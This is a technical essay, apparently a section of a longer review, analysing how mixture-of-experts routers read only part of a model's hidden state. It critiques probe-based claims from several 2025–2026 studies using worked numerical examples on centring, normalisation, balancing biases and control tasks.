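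Suppose a model selects one of two experts, whose router rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). For the state (2, 1, 5), the scores are 2 and 1, so the model selects expert 1. The visible part of the state is (2, 1, 0) and the blind part is (0, 0, 5). The third coordinate makes up 83% of the state's squared length, but changing it doesn't affect either score.

In real models the visible part has few dimensions, because models have far fewer experts per layer than entries in the hidden state. These are the upper limits for the six models that Ye and colleagues studied:

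| Model | Visible dimensions, at most | Length of hidden state | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 2,048 | 6.3% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 62 | 1,536 | 4.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 128 | 4,096 | 3.1% |
| OLMoE | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 2,048 | 3.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 2,880 | 1.1% |

A small share of the dimensions can hold a large share of the vector's length or information. The boundary is also less sharp in practice, because a coordinate can count as visible and still barely affect the score. If the first row in the example were (1, 0, 0.001), the third coordinate would be visible but would add only 0.005 to a score of 2.

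Ye and colleagues conclude that any relationship between the blind part and the same layer's routing is "purely correlative, not causal". Such correlations are easy to produce. Suppose an earlier layer adds (−1.5, 0, 10) to the hidden state of every token in program code. The state (2, 1, 5) then becomes (0.5, 1, 15), the scores become 0.5 and 1, and the token goes to expert 2. Someone could use the third coordinate alone to tell code from other text and predict the expert perfectly. But setting that coordinate back to 5 would not change the expert, while undoing the −1.5 would send the token back to expert 1.

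The proof is about directions, and a feature such as "this is code" can occupy both visible and blind directions. Even if a feature lies mostly in the blind part, its small visible part may still decide which expert runs. In the example above, about 98% of the added vector's squared length lies in blind directions, yet adding the vector changes the selection.

The proof also doesn't identify a natural set of axes within the visible part. *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, by Kirill Labzin and colleagues, shows that any rotation of this space's coordinates leaves every score unchanged if the readout is adjusted to match. The singular vectors are convenient because they are ordered by how strongly the router responds to them, but calling one of them a "syntax direction" would need separate evidence.

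### Directions that raise every score

In the example, adding (1, 1, 0) to the state raises both scores by 1. This direction is fully visible, but it can't change which expert the router selects, so the visible part of the state is larger than the part that can affect the choice.

Labzin and colleagues remove the excess by subtracting the average router row $\bar{w}$ from every row:

$$\widetilde{W} = W - \mathbf{1}\bar{w}^\top$$

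Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The subtraction shifts all of a token's scores by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. The centred matrix $\widetilde{W}$ has rank at most $N - 1$. In the example, the average row is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the centred rows are (0.5, −0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5, 0). These rows span only one direction, the difference between the first two coordinates.

Labzin and colleagues checked the construction on four models with 16 to 64 experts per layer. In each, the rank was one less than the number of experts, and the centred scores reproduced the selected set for every token. Centring removes only one dimension, but that dimension can hold most of the router's squared weight. In *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026) trained two models with one billion parameters and 64 routed experts per layer, one with an auxiliary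 balancing loss and the other with only selection biases. The average cosine similarity between different router rows at three layers was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the auxiliary loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. If all rows in a layer had the same length, a mean cosine of 0.63 would put about 64% of the router's squared weight into the common term, which adds the same amount to every score. A mean cosine of 0.13 would put about 14% there.

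Ye and colleagues also compared the average size of each coordinate of the hidden state with the average size of the router weights on that coordinate, and found a correlation of about 0.6. Among the layers they list, it ranges from 0.11 in GLM-4.5-Air to 0.87 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They conclude that routers amplify what is already strong in the hidden state. But if a coordinate is large for every token and has a similarly large weight in every router row, it would raise this correlation without affecting any choice. Repeating the calculation with centred rows, and with each coordinate's variation between tokens instead of its average size, would remove the ambiguity.

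Centring also gives a measure of how large a change must be to alter the selection. Labzin and colleagues prove that the selected set can't change if every score moves by less than half the selection margin. A selected expert's score then falls by less than half the margin and an unselected expert's rises by less than half, so the unselected expert can't overtake the selected one. In the example, the margin is 1, and the smallest edit that reaches a tie is (−0.5, 0.5, 0), with a length of about 0.71. An edit to the third coordinate can be a thousand times as long without changing the selection.

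In models that add a balancing bias after the sigmoid, however, a shift common to all experts can change the choice, so one has to keep the full visible part rather than the centred matrix. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026), a study of tiny bilingual language models, follows DeepSeek-V3 in using this rule. Suppose the raw scores are again 2 and 1, and expert 2 has a bias of 0.1. The sigmoid gives 0.88 and 0.73, so expert 1 wins by 0.88 to 0.83. Adding (2, 2, 0) to the state makes the raw scores 4 and 3. The sigmoid now gives 0.98 and 0.95, so expert 2 wins by 1.05 to 0.98.

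### Normalisation lets the blind part back in

Ye and colleagues write the scores as the router matrix times the residual stream and do not mention normalisation in their derivation. Most current models normalise first. For example, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes RMS normalisation before each mixture-of-experts block, and gpt-oss-20b is one of the six models. The proof is exact for $x$, the hidden state after normalisation, but needs two corrections to apply to $h$, the state before normalisation.

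The learned scale $\gamma$ multiplies each coordinate separately, so it can change which states affect the router's scores. Take a router row $(1, 1)$ and a state $h = (1, -1)$. Their dot product is zero, so $h$ appears to have no effect on that row's score. But if $\gamma = (2, 1)$, the rescaled state is proportional to $(2, -1)$, and its dot product with the row is no longer zero. Multiplying each column of $W$ by the matching entry of $\gamma$ before computing the decomposition corrects this.

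The other correction has no such remedy. Normalisation divides the whole state by its root mean square, which includes the blind part. A larger blind part therefore shrinks all the scores by the same factor, which is harmless to the selection without a bias but can decide it with one. Take the three-dimensional example again, set $\gamma$ to 1, and give the experts biases of 0 and 0.2:

| State before normalisation | Root mean square | Scores without bias | Scores with bias | Selected |
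|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 5) | 3.16 | 0.63, 0.32 | 0.63, 0.52 | expert 1 |
| (2, 1, 50) | 28.9 | 0.07, 0.03 | 0.07, 0.23 | expert 2 |

The switch happens when the third coordinate passes about 8.4, where the gap between the unbiased scores falls below 0.2. The bias determines the choice unless the visible part of the state is large enough, relative to the whole state, to override it.

The algebra still holds. $Wx$ depends only on the visible part of $x$, which changed from (0.63, 0.32, 0) to (0.07, 0.03, 0) between the two rows of the table. But attention layers and experts write to $h$, not to $x$. If one of them adds 45 to the third coordinate of $h$, it changes the selection even though it writes only in a direction that the decomposition labels blind. So "purely correlative" is too strong for a question about the influence of earlier components.

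Biases are common enough for this to matter. *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) describes OpenAI's reference code for gpt-oss-20b, in which the router adds a bias to each expert's score. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also includes a bias in its formula for the standard router of open-weight models. The balancing biases in DeepSeek-V3 and its successors have the same effect on selection. None of these papers measures how often the length of the blind part changes a selection, which depends on how much that length varies from token to token and how narrow the margins are. The best candidate for such a change is the first token of a sequence, which in many models has a few enormous coordinates. If those lie mostly in blind directions, the token is like the example (2, 1, 50).

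The blind part of a state can change the gate weights even when it doesn't change which experts are selected. If the biases are dropped, a third expert with the row (−1, 0, 0) is added, and the model selects two of the three, it selects experts 1 and 2 for both states in the table. A softmax over the selected experts gives them weights of 0.58 and 0.42 for (2, 1, 5), but 0.51 and 0.49 for (2, 1, 50). The blind part may therefore matter in a study that uses the gate weight as its outcome, or that adds up weights over a passage, as Bandarkar and colleagues did.

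### What the experts and later routers can use

Ye and colleagues call the visible part "control" and the blind part "content". But the selected experts receive both parts, and the proof doesn't rule out that they also use the visible part as content. Ahrac and colleagues found that experts in OLMoE do use it this way. Working on one layer at a time, they kept the selected experts and their gate weights fixed and removed the component of each expert's input along that expert's router row. For comparison, they removed components along 32 perpendicular directions derived from the same experts' weights. In 15 of 16 layers, removing the router direction raised the model's loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as removing the median comparison direction did.

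The proposed explanation comes from the training gradients. When a token with input $x$ goes to expert $i$, backpropagation adds multiples of $x$ to both the expert's router row and its input weights. Over training, both therefore accumulate the same token inputs, but with different weightings. Consistent with this, higher router scores were associated with stronger responses inside the selected expert in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

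If this is right, a router row is roughly a running summary of the tokens that its expert has received. Ahrac and colleagues built a router in which each row was a moving average of its expert's inputs and received no gradient. Its training perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.40, against 15.01 for a learned router with the same kind of balancing. The gap was concentrated on rare tokens and on tokens with narrow margins, so learned routers do more than average. But to the extent that rows are averages, they contain whatever features tended to occur together in an expert's tokens. A direction can therefore be visible to the router because it usually accompanied a useful one in training, and we cannot distinguish the two from the weights alone.

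The proof also applies only to the layer's own router. The part of the state that doesn't affect this router's scores stays in the residual stream, and it can affect the next router's scores because that router has different rows. If the next layer's rows were (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0), and nothing else changed, the state (2, 1, 5) would get scores of 5 and 2, and the third coordinate would decide the selection.

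Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 routers that each read up to 128 directions in the hidden state, for a total of up to 6,144. The hidden state has only 2,048 dimensions, so there may be no direction that goes unread by every router. In gpt-oss-20b, the 24 routers together can read at most 768 of the hidden state's 2,880 dimensions, which leaves at least 2,112 that no router reads directly. Information in those dimensions can still affect later selections, because attention and experts can copy it into directions that a later router reads.

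Changing individual facts in a model by editing an expert's weights can also affect routing. The edit alters what the expert writes into the residual stream, and later routers may then select different experts for unrelated prompts. This could happen even if the edit had no effect on the router in the expert's own layer. *MoEEdit* (2026) describes an editing method that filters each weight change so that the expert's output stays nearly the same on a set of prompts that the edit should leave alone.

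### Routers that are not a single matrix

According to Yoon and colleagues, the standard router in open-weight models is a single linear projection, but there are exceptions. For example, DeepSeek-V4's first three mixture-of-experts layers use hash routing, which has no matrix to decompose.

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the router in ZAYA1-8B, a model from the American company Zyphra. A matrix first compresses the hidden state from 2,048 entries to 256. The router adds a multiple of the previous layer's compressed state, normalises the sum, and passes it through a three-layer neural network that produces scores for 16 experts. The model then applies a softmax to the scores, adds a balancing bias, and selects one expert.

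Part of the guarantee still holds, because the compression matrix discards at least 1,792 of the 2,048 dimensions, and changes along those do not reach the router through this layer's input. The remaining space can have up to 256 dimensions, compared with at most 16 for a linear router with 16 experts. Directions in that space no longer have fixed weights for each expert, so the same direction may favour expert 3 for one token and expert 9 for another, depending on the rest of the compressed state. Because the previous layer's state is also mixed in, a direction discarded at this layer can still affect routing if the previous layer's compression kept it.

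### Does similarity of hidden states explain expert use?

Unlike Ye and colleagues, who derive their split from the router's weights, Wang and colleagues start from the hidden states. As the previous section noted, they claim that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but their measurements support only sufficiency.

The example shows that "necessary" can't have its usual meaning. The states (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.67, yet their scores are identical with or without normalisation. Wang and colleagues do not deny such cases, and their bound allows them because it sets only a maximum on the difference between scores.

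Within one layer, the hidden state is the only input to the router that differs between tokens. A difference in hidden states is therefore necessary for a difference in scores, and in this sense "necessary" is correct. But this is the contrapositive of the claim that the hidden state is sufficient to determine the scores, so it adds nothing to that claim.

A true two-way statement is available if one compares only the visible parts. For two states $a$ and $b$ after normalisation,

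$$\sigma_{\min} \lVert P(a - b) \rVert \le \lVert W(a - b) \rVert \le \sigma_{\max} \lVert P(a - b) \rVert$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest nonzero singular values of $W$. This follows directly from the decomposition. Scores are close if the visible parts are close, and identical only if the visible parts are identical. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is tiny, though, fairly different visible parts can still give nearly equal scores. For the selection itself, even similarity of the visible parts is unnecessary. The states (2, 1, 5) and (20, 1, 5) both go to expert 1.

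Wang and colleagues' own refinement goes part of the way towards this. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the $r$ directions that hold most of the squared length of the hidden states in a sample of text. They split the difference between two states into a part inside those directions and a part outside, and apply the triangle inequality:

$$\lVert W(a - b) \rVert \le \lVert W\Pi \rVert \, \lVert \Pi(a - b) \rVert + \lVert W(I - \Pi)(a - b) \rVert$$

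The factor $\lVert W\Pi \rVert$ measures how well the router aligns with the data. If text varied only along the third coordinate of the example, this factor would be zero, and the bound would correctly imply equal scores for (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5). The simple bound, which uses the full size of $W$, would allow a score difference of 10.

Their check compared every pair of tokens from 16 sequences of web text, at the middle layer of five models. When the distance between two tokens' router scores is plotted against the distance between their hidden states, the points form a triangle. Tokens with close hidden states have similar scores, while tokens with distant hidden states have scores that range from similar to very different. One would expect this pattern if much of the distance between hidden states lay in directions that have little effect on the router's scores. The same comparison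 between whole passages, 100 of web text and 100 of mathematics, found a strong correlation between how similar their average hidden states were and how similar their expert use was.

The bound is loose. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the actual score differences fell far below both the simple and the refined version, which were close to each other because the trained router is already well aligned with the data. The part of the refined bound that Wang and colleagues treat as negligible also affects selection. In one test, they kept only the 1,200 strongest of 2,048 data directions and compared the selected experts with the originals. The top-ranked expert mostly stayed the same, but the sixth-ranked expert changed for more than 40% of tokens. Removing directions that hold very little of the hidden state's length changed which experts ranked near the cut-off, where the gaps between scores tend to be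 small.

So hidden-state similarity broadly predicts expert use but fails for the experts near the cut-off. It is also hard to translate into human categories, and whether two texts share a subject seems to be a poor guide to it. Wang and colleagues took solutions to 30 competition problems by 60 different models and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than one model's solutions to different problems did. In the last layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and an encyclopedia passage about Wimbledon used almost the same experts while the model processed them as prompts, but expert use diverged once the model began to write its answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late hidden states mostly reflect the opening words of the coming reply, which barely vary in this model.

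### How load balancing shapes what the router ignores

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about training with a load-balancing loss. Suppose every hidden state is a shared vector plus an individual deviation, $x_t = \mu + \xi_t$, and the deviations average to zero. If the router responded to $\mu$ more strongly for some experts than for others, those experts would have an advantage on every token. According to the theorem, the loss removes this advantage.

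The proof assumes small scores, for which the softmax is nearly linear. Averaged over tokens, the deviations cancel, and the mean probabilities are approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} + \frac{1}{N}\widetilde{W}\mu$$

The simplified balancing loss in the proof is the squared distance between these means and an even split, which is about $\lVert \widetilde{W}\mu \rVert^2 / N^2$. The loss is close to its minimum only if $\widetilde{W}\mu \approx 0$, which means that the shared vector has moved to where it has almost no effect on the centred router's output.

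In the two-expert example, let $\mu = (3, 0, 0)$. The original rows give it scores of 3 and 0, so most tokens go to expert 1. With rows (0.5, 0, 0) and (0.5, 1, 0), both experts score 1.5 on $\mu$, and the sign of a token's second coordinate determines which expert it goes to. The first coordinate still changes the scores the raw matrix produces, but it changes both equally, so it no longer affects the choice.

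The assumptions limit how much this explains about real routers. A router that strongly prefers some experts doesn't have small scores, and real training combines balancing with next-token prediction. Wang and colleagues therefore expect to see the effect only in part. In gpt-oss-20b, which its developers trained with an auxiliary loss, they found that hidden states grow more alike with depth while the router responds less to their shared direction. They did not find this weaker response in Trinity-Mini-Base, which has no such loss. But that model was also trained with a different optimiser, and its hidden states did not grow more alike, so there was less to suppress. They also measured how strongly the router's raw rows respond to the shared direction, while the theorem requires only that the rows respond equally.

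Ahrac and colleagues control for more of this, since their two models share an architecture, an optimiser and a starting point. The rise in similarity between router rows fits the theorem's condition if the rows came to share a large response to $\mu$. They suggest that the rows grow similar because the auxiliary loss updates every row with a multiple of every token's input, including tokens that the row's expert never processed, so all rows can absorb the average hidden state.

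The balancing loss alone does not easily explain why the rows became alike. It depends on the scores through a softmax, which is unchanged when the same amount is added to every score, so for each token the changes it makes to the rows sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, it therefore can't move the average row. The AdamW optimiser breaks this exact cancellation by rescaling each weight's update separately, but a more direct possible cause is the "z-loss" that was also used in the run with the auxiliary loss. The z-loss penalises the squared logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores. With 64 experts, equal scores incur no penalty when each is about −4.2, and a router without a bias can lower all its scores together only through a component that its rows share. A third run, with the balancing loss but without the z-loss, would show which of the two made the rows alike.

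## What probes show about information the router cannot read

The router's weights determine which directions of the hidden state can affect the scores. They don't show what information lies in those directions, or how much of it the blind part also contains. To find out, Ye and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from a vector, on the visible and blind parts separately. They ran six models on about two million tokens of web text and recorded only the highest-scoring expert at each layer. The probes had to predict this top-1 expert either at the same layer or at the next one. The approximate accuracies were:

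| Input to the probe | Expert at the same layer | Expert at the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Router-blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

The models have 32 to 128 experts per layer, so uniform guessing would be right 1% to 3% of the time.

The 99% follows almost from the definition, because the visible part determines every score and a linear probe could reach 100% by copying the router's weights and any biases. Ye and colleagues treat the figure as a validation of their decomposition. That is fair, because a mistake in the projection would have lowered it, but the figure does not show which features the router uses. The 67% is more surprising, because the blind part contributes nothing to the scores at its own layer, yet a classifier given only this part predicts the right expert for two tokens out of three.

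### How a part without influence can predict the choice

The part of the hidden state that the router can read and the part it cannot are projections of the same vector, so the same earlier computation produced both. If an earlier layer adds a vector to the residual stream when it processes mathematical text, that vector will usually have a component in each part.

Suppose a model has two experts and a two-dimensional state $x = (v, b)$, measured after normalisation. The router has rows (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and no bias term, so it selects expert 1 if $v$ is positive and expert 2 if $v$ is negative. Half the tokens come from maths texts and half from recipes. Earlier layers set $b$ to 5 in maths and to −5 in recipes. The topic also pushes $v$ up in maths and down in recipes, but other properties of the token sometimes outweigh it, so $v$ is positive for 90% of maths tokens and 10% of recipe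 tokens.

A probe that receives only $b$ can guess expert 1 for maths and expert 2 for recipes, and it will be right 90% of the time. But setting $b$ to −5 for every token would not change a single selection. In the "do" notation from the first section,

$$p(\text{expert 1} \mid b = 5) = 0.9, \qquad p(\text{expert 1} \mid do(b := 5)) = 0.5$$

The first number is expert 1's share of maths tokens. The second is its share of all tokens, which stays at one half because the edit does not change $v$. The topic affects both $b$ and the selection, which is why they are correlated.

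Suppose the next layer's router has the rows (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the hidden state reaches it unchanged. That layer selects expert 1 if $b$ is positive.

| Part | Selection at | Accuracy of the best probe | Selections that change if the part's sign is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | this layer | 100% | 100% |
| $v$ | next layer | 90% | 0% |
| $b$ | this layer | 90% | 0% |
| $b$ | next layer | 100% | 100% |

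The number $b$ has no effect on expert selection at one layer but fully determines it at the next, because the second router reads a different direction. The labels "visible" and "blind" therefore apply to a hidden state only relative to a particular router.

### Do experts prepare the next router's input?

Using probes, Ye and colleagues found that the part the router can read predicts the current expert well but the next one badly, and that the part it cannot read predicts the next one better. From this they infer a causal "hand-off", in which "experts transform content to prepare the next control signal."

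The example above has the same qualitative pattern although its experts write nothing at all, so the pattern isn't evidence that experts do this. To see what would be, let $W'$ be the next router's matrix, $y$ the output of the current layer's experts, and $a$ what the next layer's attention adds. Leaving out normalisation, the next router's scores are

$$W'h' = W'h_{\text{vis}} + W'h_{\text{blind}} + W'y + W'a$$

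The hand-off claim is about the third term, but a probe trained on $h_{\text{blind}}$ can succeed because of the second term, which reaches the next router without any contribution from the experts. The second term probably matters, because each router in OLMoE reads at most 64 of 2,048 dimensions. If the next router's rows pointed in random directions, about 97% of their squared length would lie in the current router's blind directions.

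Engineers use this carry-over to load expert weights before a layer needs them. *MoE-CORE* (2026) describes a system that takes the current layer's hidden state, before that layer's experts have contributed to it, and gives it to the next layer's router. The system uses the resulting ranking to decide which experts to fetch. According to *SeqMoE* (2026), the accuracy of such methods falls quickly with distance, which limits them to looking one to three layers ahead. Experts and attention must therefore change the routing-relevant part of the state substantially over several layers, but this doesn't show how much of the change comes from each.

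Ahrac and colleagues found that experts in OLMoE also use information the router can read. What experts write for the next router may therefore depend on either that information or the information their own router cannot read.

The probe accuracies support Ye and colleagues' account less well than they suggest. They describe the visible part as containing "almost no information" about the next expert, but the probe's 35% accuracy is more than ten times what uniform guessing would achieve. They also write that the pattern "flips" for the blind part, but their figures show that it predicts the current expert with about 67% accuracy and the next with 65% to 75%, so it predicts both about equally well.

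Labzin and colleagues provide more direct evidence that routing information persists. They took the visible part of the centred router in four models and fitted a separate linear map from each layer's visible part to the next layer's. These maps explained 49% to 79% of the variance on held-out text. When they rotated every layer's coordinates so that the same token had similar coordinates throughout the model, a single map for all layers explained 39% to 71%, compared with 3% to 22% without the rotation. Much of what looks like a new signal at each layer is thus a predictable transformation of the old one, expressed in different directions. This contradicts Ye and colleagues' statement that what drives routing at one layer "becomes irrelevant at the next", at least if "irrelevant" means carrying no information.

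### Comparing parts of very different sizes

In the six models, the blind part has 15 to 89 times as many dimensions as the visible part, so a probe on the blind part has many more inputs to combine. It could score higher for that reason even if routing information were spread evenly over the hidden state. This may explain some of the gap between 35% and 65–75% at the next layer.

The same imbalance affects another of Ye and colleagues' measurements, the cosine similarity between each token's blind parts at neighbouring layers. This settled between 0.75 and 0.90, while the visible parts were much less similar. They conclude that the control signal rotates while content accumulates.

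But neighbouring layers have different routers, so their visible parts are projections onto different subspaces. Even an unchanged hidden state would have different visible parts at the two layers. Suppose each router reads a randomly oriented subspace that contains a fraction $f$ of all dimensions. Each projection then keeps about $f$ of the state's squared length, and the dot product of the two projections averages $f^2\lVert h \rVert^2$. The cosine similarity is therefore roughly

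$$\frac{f^2 \lVert h \rVert^2}{\sqrt{f}\,\lVert h \rVert \cdot \sqrt{f}\,\lVert h \rVert} = f$$

By the same argument, the similarity is $1 - f$ for the blind parts. With OLMoE's 64 visible dimensions out of 2,048, an unchanged hidden state would have a similarity of about 0.03 in the visible part and 0.97 in the blind part. Real routers are not randomly oriented, so these are not predictions for OLMoE, but they show that the projections alone can produce a large gap. A better baseline would project one layer's hidden state with both routers, which would separate the effect of the change in subspace from that of the change in state.

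To control for dimension, Labzin and colleagues compared the visible part of the centred router with an equal number of principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most. They trained decoders of equal size to reconstruct the router scores from each, then measured recall, the share of the router's selected experts that also appear in the decoder's top k. Separately, they used $R^2$, the share of variance explained, to measure how well each representation predicts its own value one layer later.

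| Model | Top-k recall, visible part | Top-k recall, principal components | Next-layer $R^2$, visible part | Next-layer $R^2$, principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.998 | 0.669 | 0.500 | 0.788 |
| Granite | 0.999 | 0.798 | 0.542 | 0.855 |
| IBM shared-expert model | 0.998 | 0.589 | 0.371 | 0.806 |
| Phi-tiny | 0.989 | 0.405 | 0.424 | 0.861 |

The principal components change more predictably from layer to layer, but they are a worse guide to the selected experts. So a representation's stability across depth is a poor measure of its relevance to routing. The two $R^2$ columns have different targets, so the higher values for principal components do not mean that they predict the next router's choices better.

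The near-perfect recall of the visible part again follows from the algebra. The 0.669 for OLMoE is more interesting, because it means that 63 directions chosen without reference to the router are enough to recover more than five of the eight selected experts. (Its resemblance to Ye and colleagues' 67% is a coincidence, since theirs is top-1 accuracy across six models and this is recall of the whole set in one.) This still isn't a clean test of the blind part, because the leading principal components can overlap with the visible directions. Taking principal components of the blind part alone, at the same rank as the router, would show how much of the blind part's predictive power is due to its size.

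Labzin and colleagues also varied the number of visible dimensions they kept in OLMoE. With two, the shared map reached an $R^2$ of 0.695, but the predicted states recovered only 32% of the selected experts. With all 63, $R^2$ fell to 0.487 and the share of experts recovered rose to 70%. The few dimensions that evolve most smoothly evidently leave out much of the detail that distinguishes the experts.

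### Language, token identity and position

Ye and colleagues also trained probes to recover three surface features: the language of the text, the token's identity, and its position in the sequence. They report results as normalised mutual information so that features with different numbers of categories can be compared. In all six models, the blind part contained more of this information than the visible part. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrowed towards the first and last. They conclude that routing in the middle of the network "bypasses" surface features, and that this is why earlier studies found only weak correlations between routing and those features.

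Here too the blind part had far more dimensions, and even a little language information in the visible part could decide a selection. One would need to know whether the visible part contains less language information than other subspaces of the same size, and then whether removing that information changes any selections.

A low probe score also doesn't prove that the information is absent. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from certain middle-layer tokens. Yet replacing those tokens' internal states with states from another image changed the model's answer. In the last layer, probes could easily decode the count from tokens that no longer affected the answer.

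The claim about language has some independent support. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, found that only 3 of 16 middle layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B separated languages at the one token position they measured. The claim also agrees with the translation experiments by Bandarkar and colleagues, in which routing differed least between languages in the middle layers.

If the router does largely ignore language, the reason may be load balancing rather than the use of something more abstract. Wang and colleagues argue that load balancing trains routers to ignore whatever the hidden states have in common. They suggest that balancing over small batches could therefore erase differences in routing between subjects, since the tokens in a small batch tend to share a subject. The same argument applies to language, because balancing within batches that are mostly in one language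 penalizes a router for sending all English tokens to the same experts. Comparing models that differ only in the size of the balancing batch would test this explanation.

Two other studies, however, suggest that the visible parts do carry information about token identity. Nuriyev and Kulp trained a small neural network to identify a token using only the experts it selected in the 24 layers of gpt-oss-20b, one of Ye and colleagues' six models. The network was right 63.1% of the time, choosing from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. Expert selections depend only on the visible parts and constant biases, so the visible parts of all layers together must contain at least that much information about the token. Most of it could come from the first and last layers, which would be compatible with Ye and colleagues' result. But Hayashi and colleagues found in a larger Qwen model that identical tokens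 in matching programs shared far more experts than different tokens did, including in the middle layers.

The token probe also covered only the 100 most frequent token IDs. In web text these are mostly punctuation and short function words, whose role depends heavily on context. For example, Ye and colleagues show that the colon can take several expert paths. A name or a technical term may be easier to identify from the part visible to the router.

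### Are the largest coordinates sufficient?

Ye and colleagues make a stronger causal claim, that the hidden-state coordinates with the largest average magnitude are "causally sufficient" to drive the routing decision. For each layer, they trained a logistic regression to predict the top-1 expert from the top 2% of coordinates, about 40 in OLMoE. At the layers they list, its accuracy ranged from 31% to 78%, compared with 1% to 6% for a random 2% of coordinates. Accuracy levelled off once the probe had the top 2% to 5%. They present these results as causal validation.

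A probe cannot establish that the router uses a piece of information, because the probe learns its own weights instead of using the router's. Suppose topic sets the hidden state to (10, 1) for maths and (−10, −1) for recipes, and the router compares its two experts using only the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate would predict every selection. But if we kept the first coordinate and set the second to its average of zero, the two experts would tie, because the router ignores the first coordinate.

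The real large coordinates probably influence routing, since router weights also tend to be larger there. To test whether they are sufficient, one can keep each token's top 2% of coordinates, replace the rest with their averages, apply the router's own matrix and bias, and count how often the top expert stays the same. This requires no training. Averaging the large coordinates instead and keeping the rest intact would test whether they are necessary. The full set of selected experts may well stay the same less often than the top expert, because the margins near the cut-off tend to be narrow.

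The probe was also wrong for between 22% and 69% of tokens, so its accuracy is modest for a claim of sufficiency. The random baseline may also be too weak. Common software for logistic regression penalises large weights by default. A coordinate with small values needs a large weight to have any effect, so the penalty puts it at a disadvantage even if it is as informative as a coordinate with large values. Ye and colleagues don't report rescaling the coordinates before training. Giving every coordinate the same variance would separate how informative a coordinate is from how large its values are.

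### Predicting the next choice from earlier choices

Researchers can also predict a router's scores without the hidden state, using the experts selected for the same token in earlier layers. In *Beyond the Previous Layer*, Li, Tahara and Sei (2026) tested whether the choice of experts or the experts' output matters more. They predicted the router scores at OLMoE's layer 12 from records of the previous 11 layers, with each record compressed to 32 numbers.

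| Record of layers 1–11 | $R^2$ for the scores at layer 12 |
|---|---|
| Which experts the token selected | 0.670 |
| Expert outputs, ordered by router rank | 0.067 |
| Sum of the expert outputs | 0.201 |
| Expert outputs, labelled by expert | 0.340 |
| Selections and outputs ordered by rank | 0.667 |

Earlier selections more plausibly predict the scores because they summarize the token's hidden state than because they drive later selections. Each selection shows on which side of several boundaries that state lay, and much of the state persists to layer 12. In OLMoE, a selection can affect later layers only through what the selected experts write into the residual stream. If this influence explained the predictive power of past selections, a complete record of those outputs should predict the scores at least as well.

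The comparison doesn't prove this, because compression to 32 numbers retained 52% of the variance in the selections but only 15% of the variance in the labelled outputs. Ordering the outputs by rank also puts different experts' outputs in the same slot for different tokens, which makes them hard for a linear probe to use. The low value of 0.067 therefore shows that this probe could not recover the information, but the outputs may still have contained it.

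Li and colleagues then tested whether the most recent selection already contains all the useful information. In OLMoE, using selections from eleven earlier layers instead of one raised $R^2$ from 0.599 to 0.665. They repeated the test in JetMoE with a preregistered plan. Using four earlier layers instead of one raised $R^2$ from 0.209 to 0.352 at layer 12, and from 0.139 to 0.344 at layer 20.

A probe that receives more history also has more inputs and parameters, so they checked whether a better probe could extract the same information from the latest selection alone. At layer 12, a small neural network that received only the latest selection scored 0.211, and 0.218 when it had as many parameters as the network that received the full history. The network with the full history scored 0.382. This control is stronger than the one Ye and colleagues used for their two parts, but the samples were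 small (512 training tokens and 256 test tokens).

The gain doesn't mean that the router remembers earlier choices, and Li and colleagues say their findings do not establish causal memory. Their baseline contains only the identities of the latest experts, while the router receives the whole hidden state. JetMoE selects two of eight experts, which allows only 28 possible sets, so one selection can convey less than five bits about the token. Several selections would naturally describe the hidden state better than one. OLMoE selects 8 of 64 experts, so each selection can convey much more, which may be why earlier selections added less there.

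### Controls for what the probe itself learns

A probe can score well by memorising labels, even if the vector doesn't contain the property in any useful form. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They assigned each word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trained a probe to predict it. Since the labels mean nothing, the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task.

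On part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Selectivity, the gap between the two scores, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the network. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first layer.

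Something similar could account for some of the blind part's 67%. Suppose the most common expert for each token ID is correct 60% of the time. A probe that recovers the token ID and memorises a table of these experts would then score 60% without using context. Ye and colleagues' own measurements show that token identity is easiest to recover from the blind part. A control task that gives each token ID a random "expert" would measure how well a probe can learn such a table from each part. The accuracy of the table itself would be a simpler baseline.

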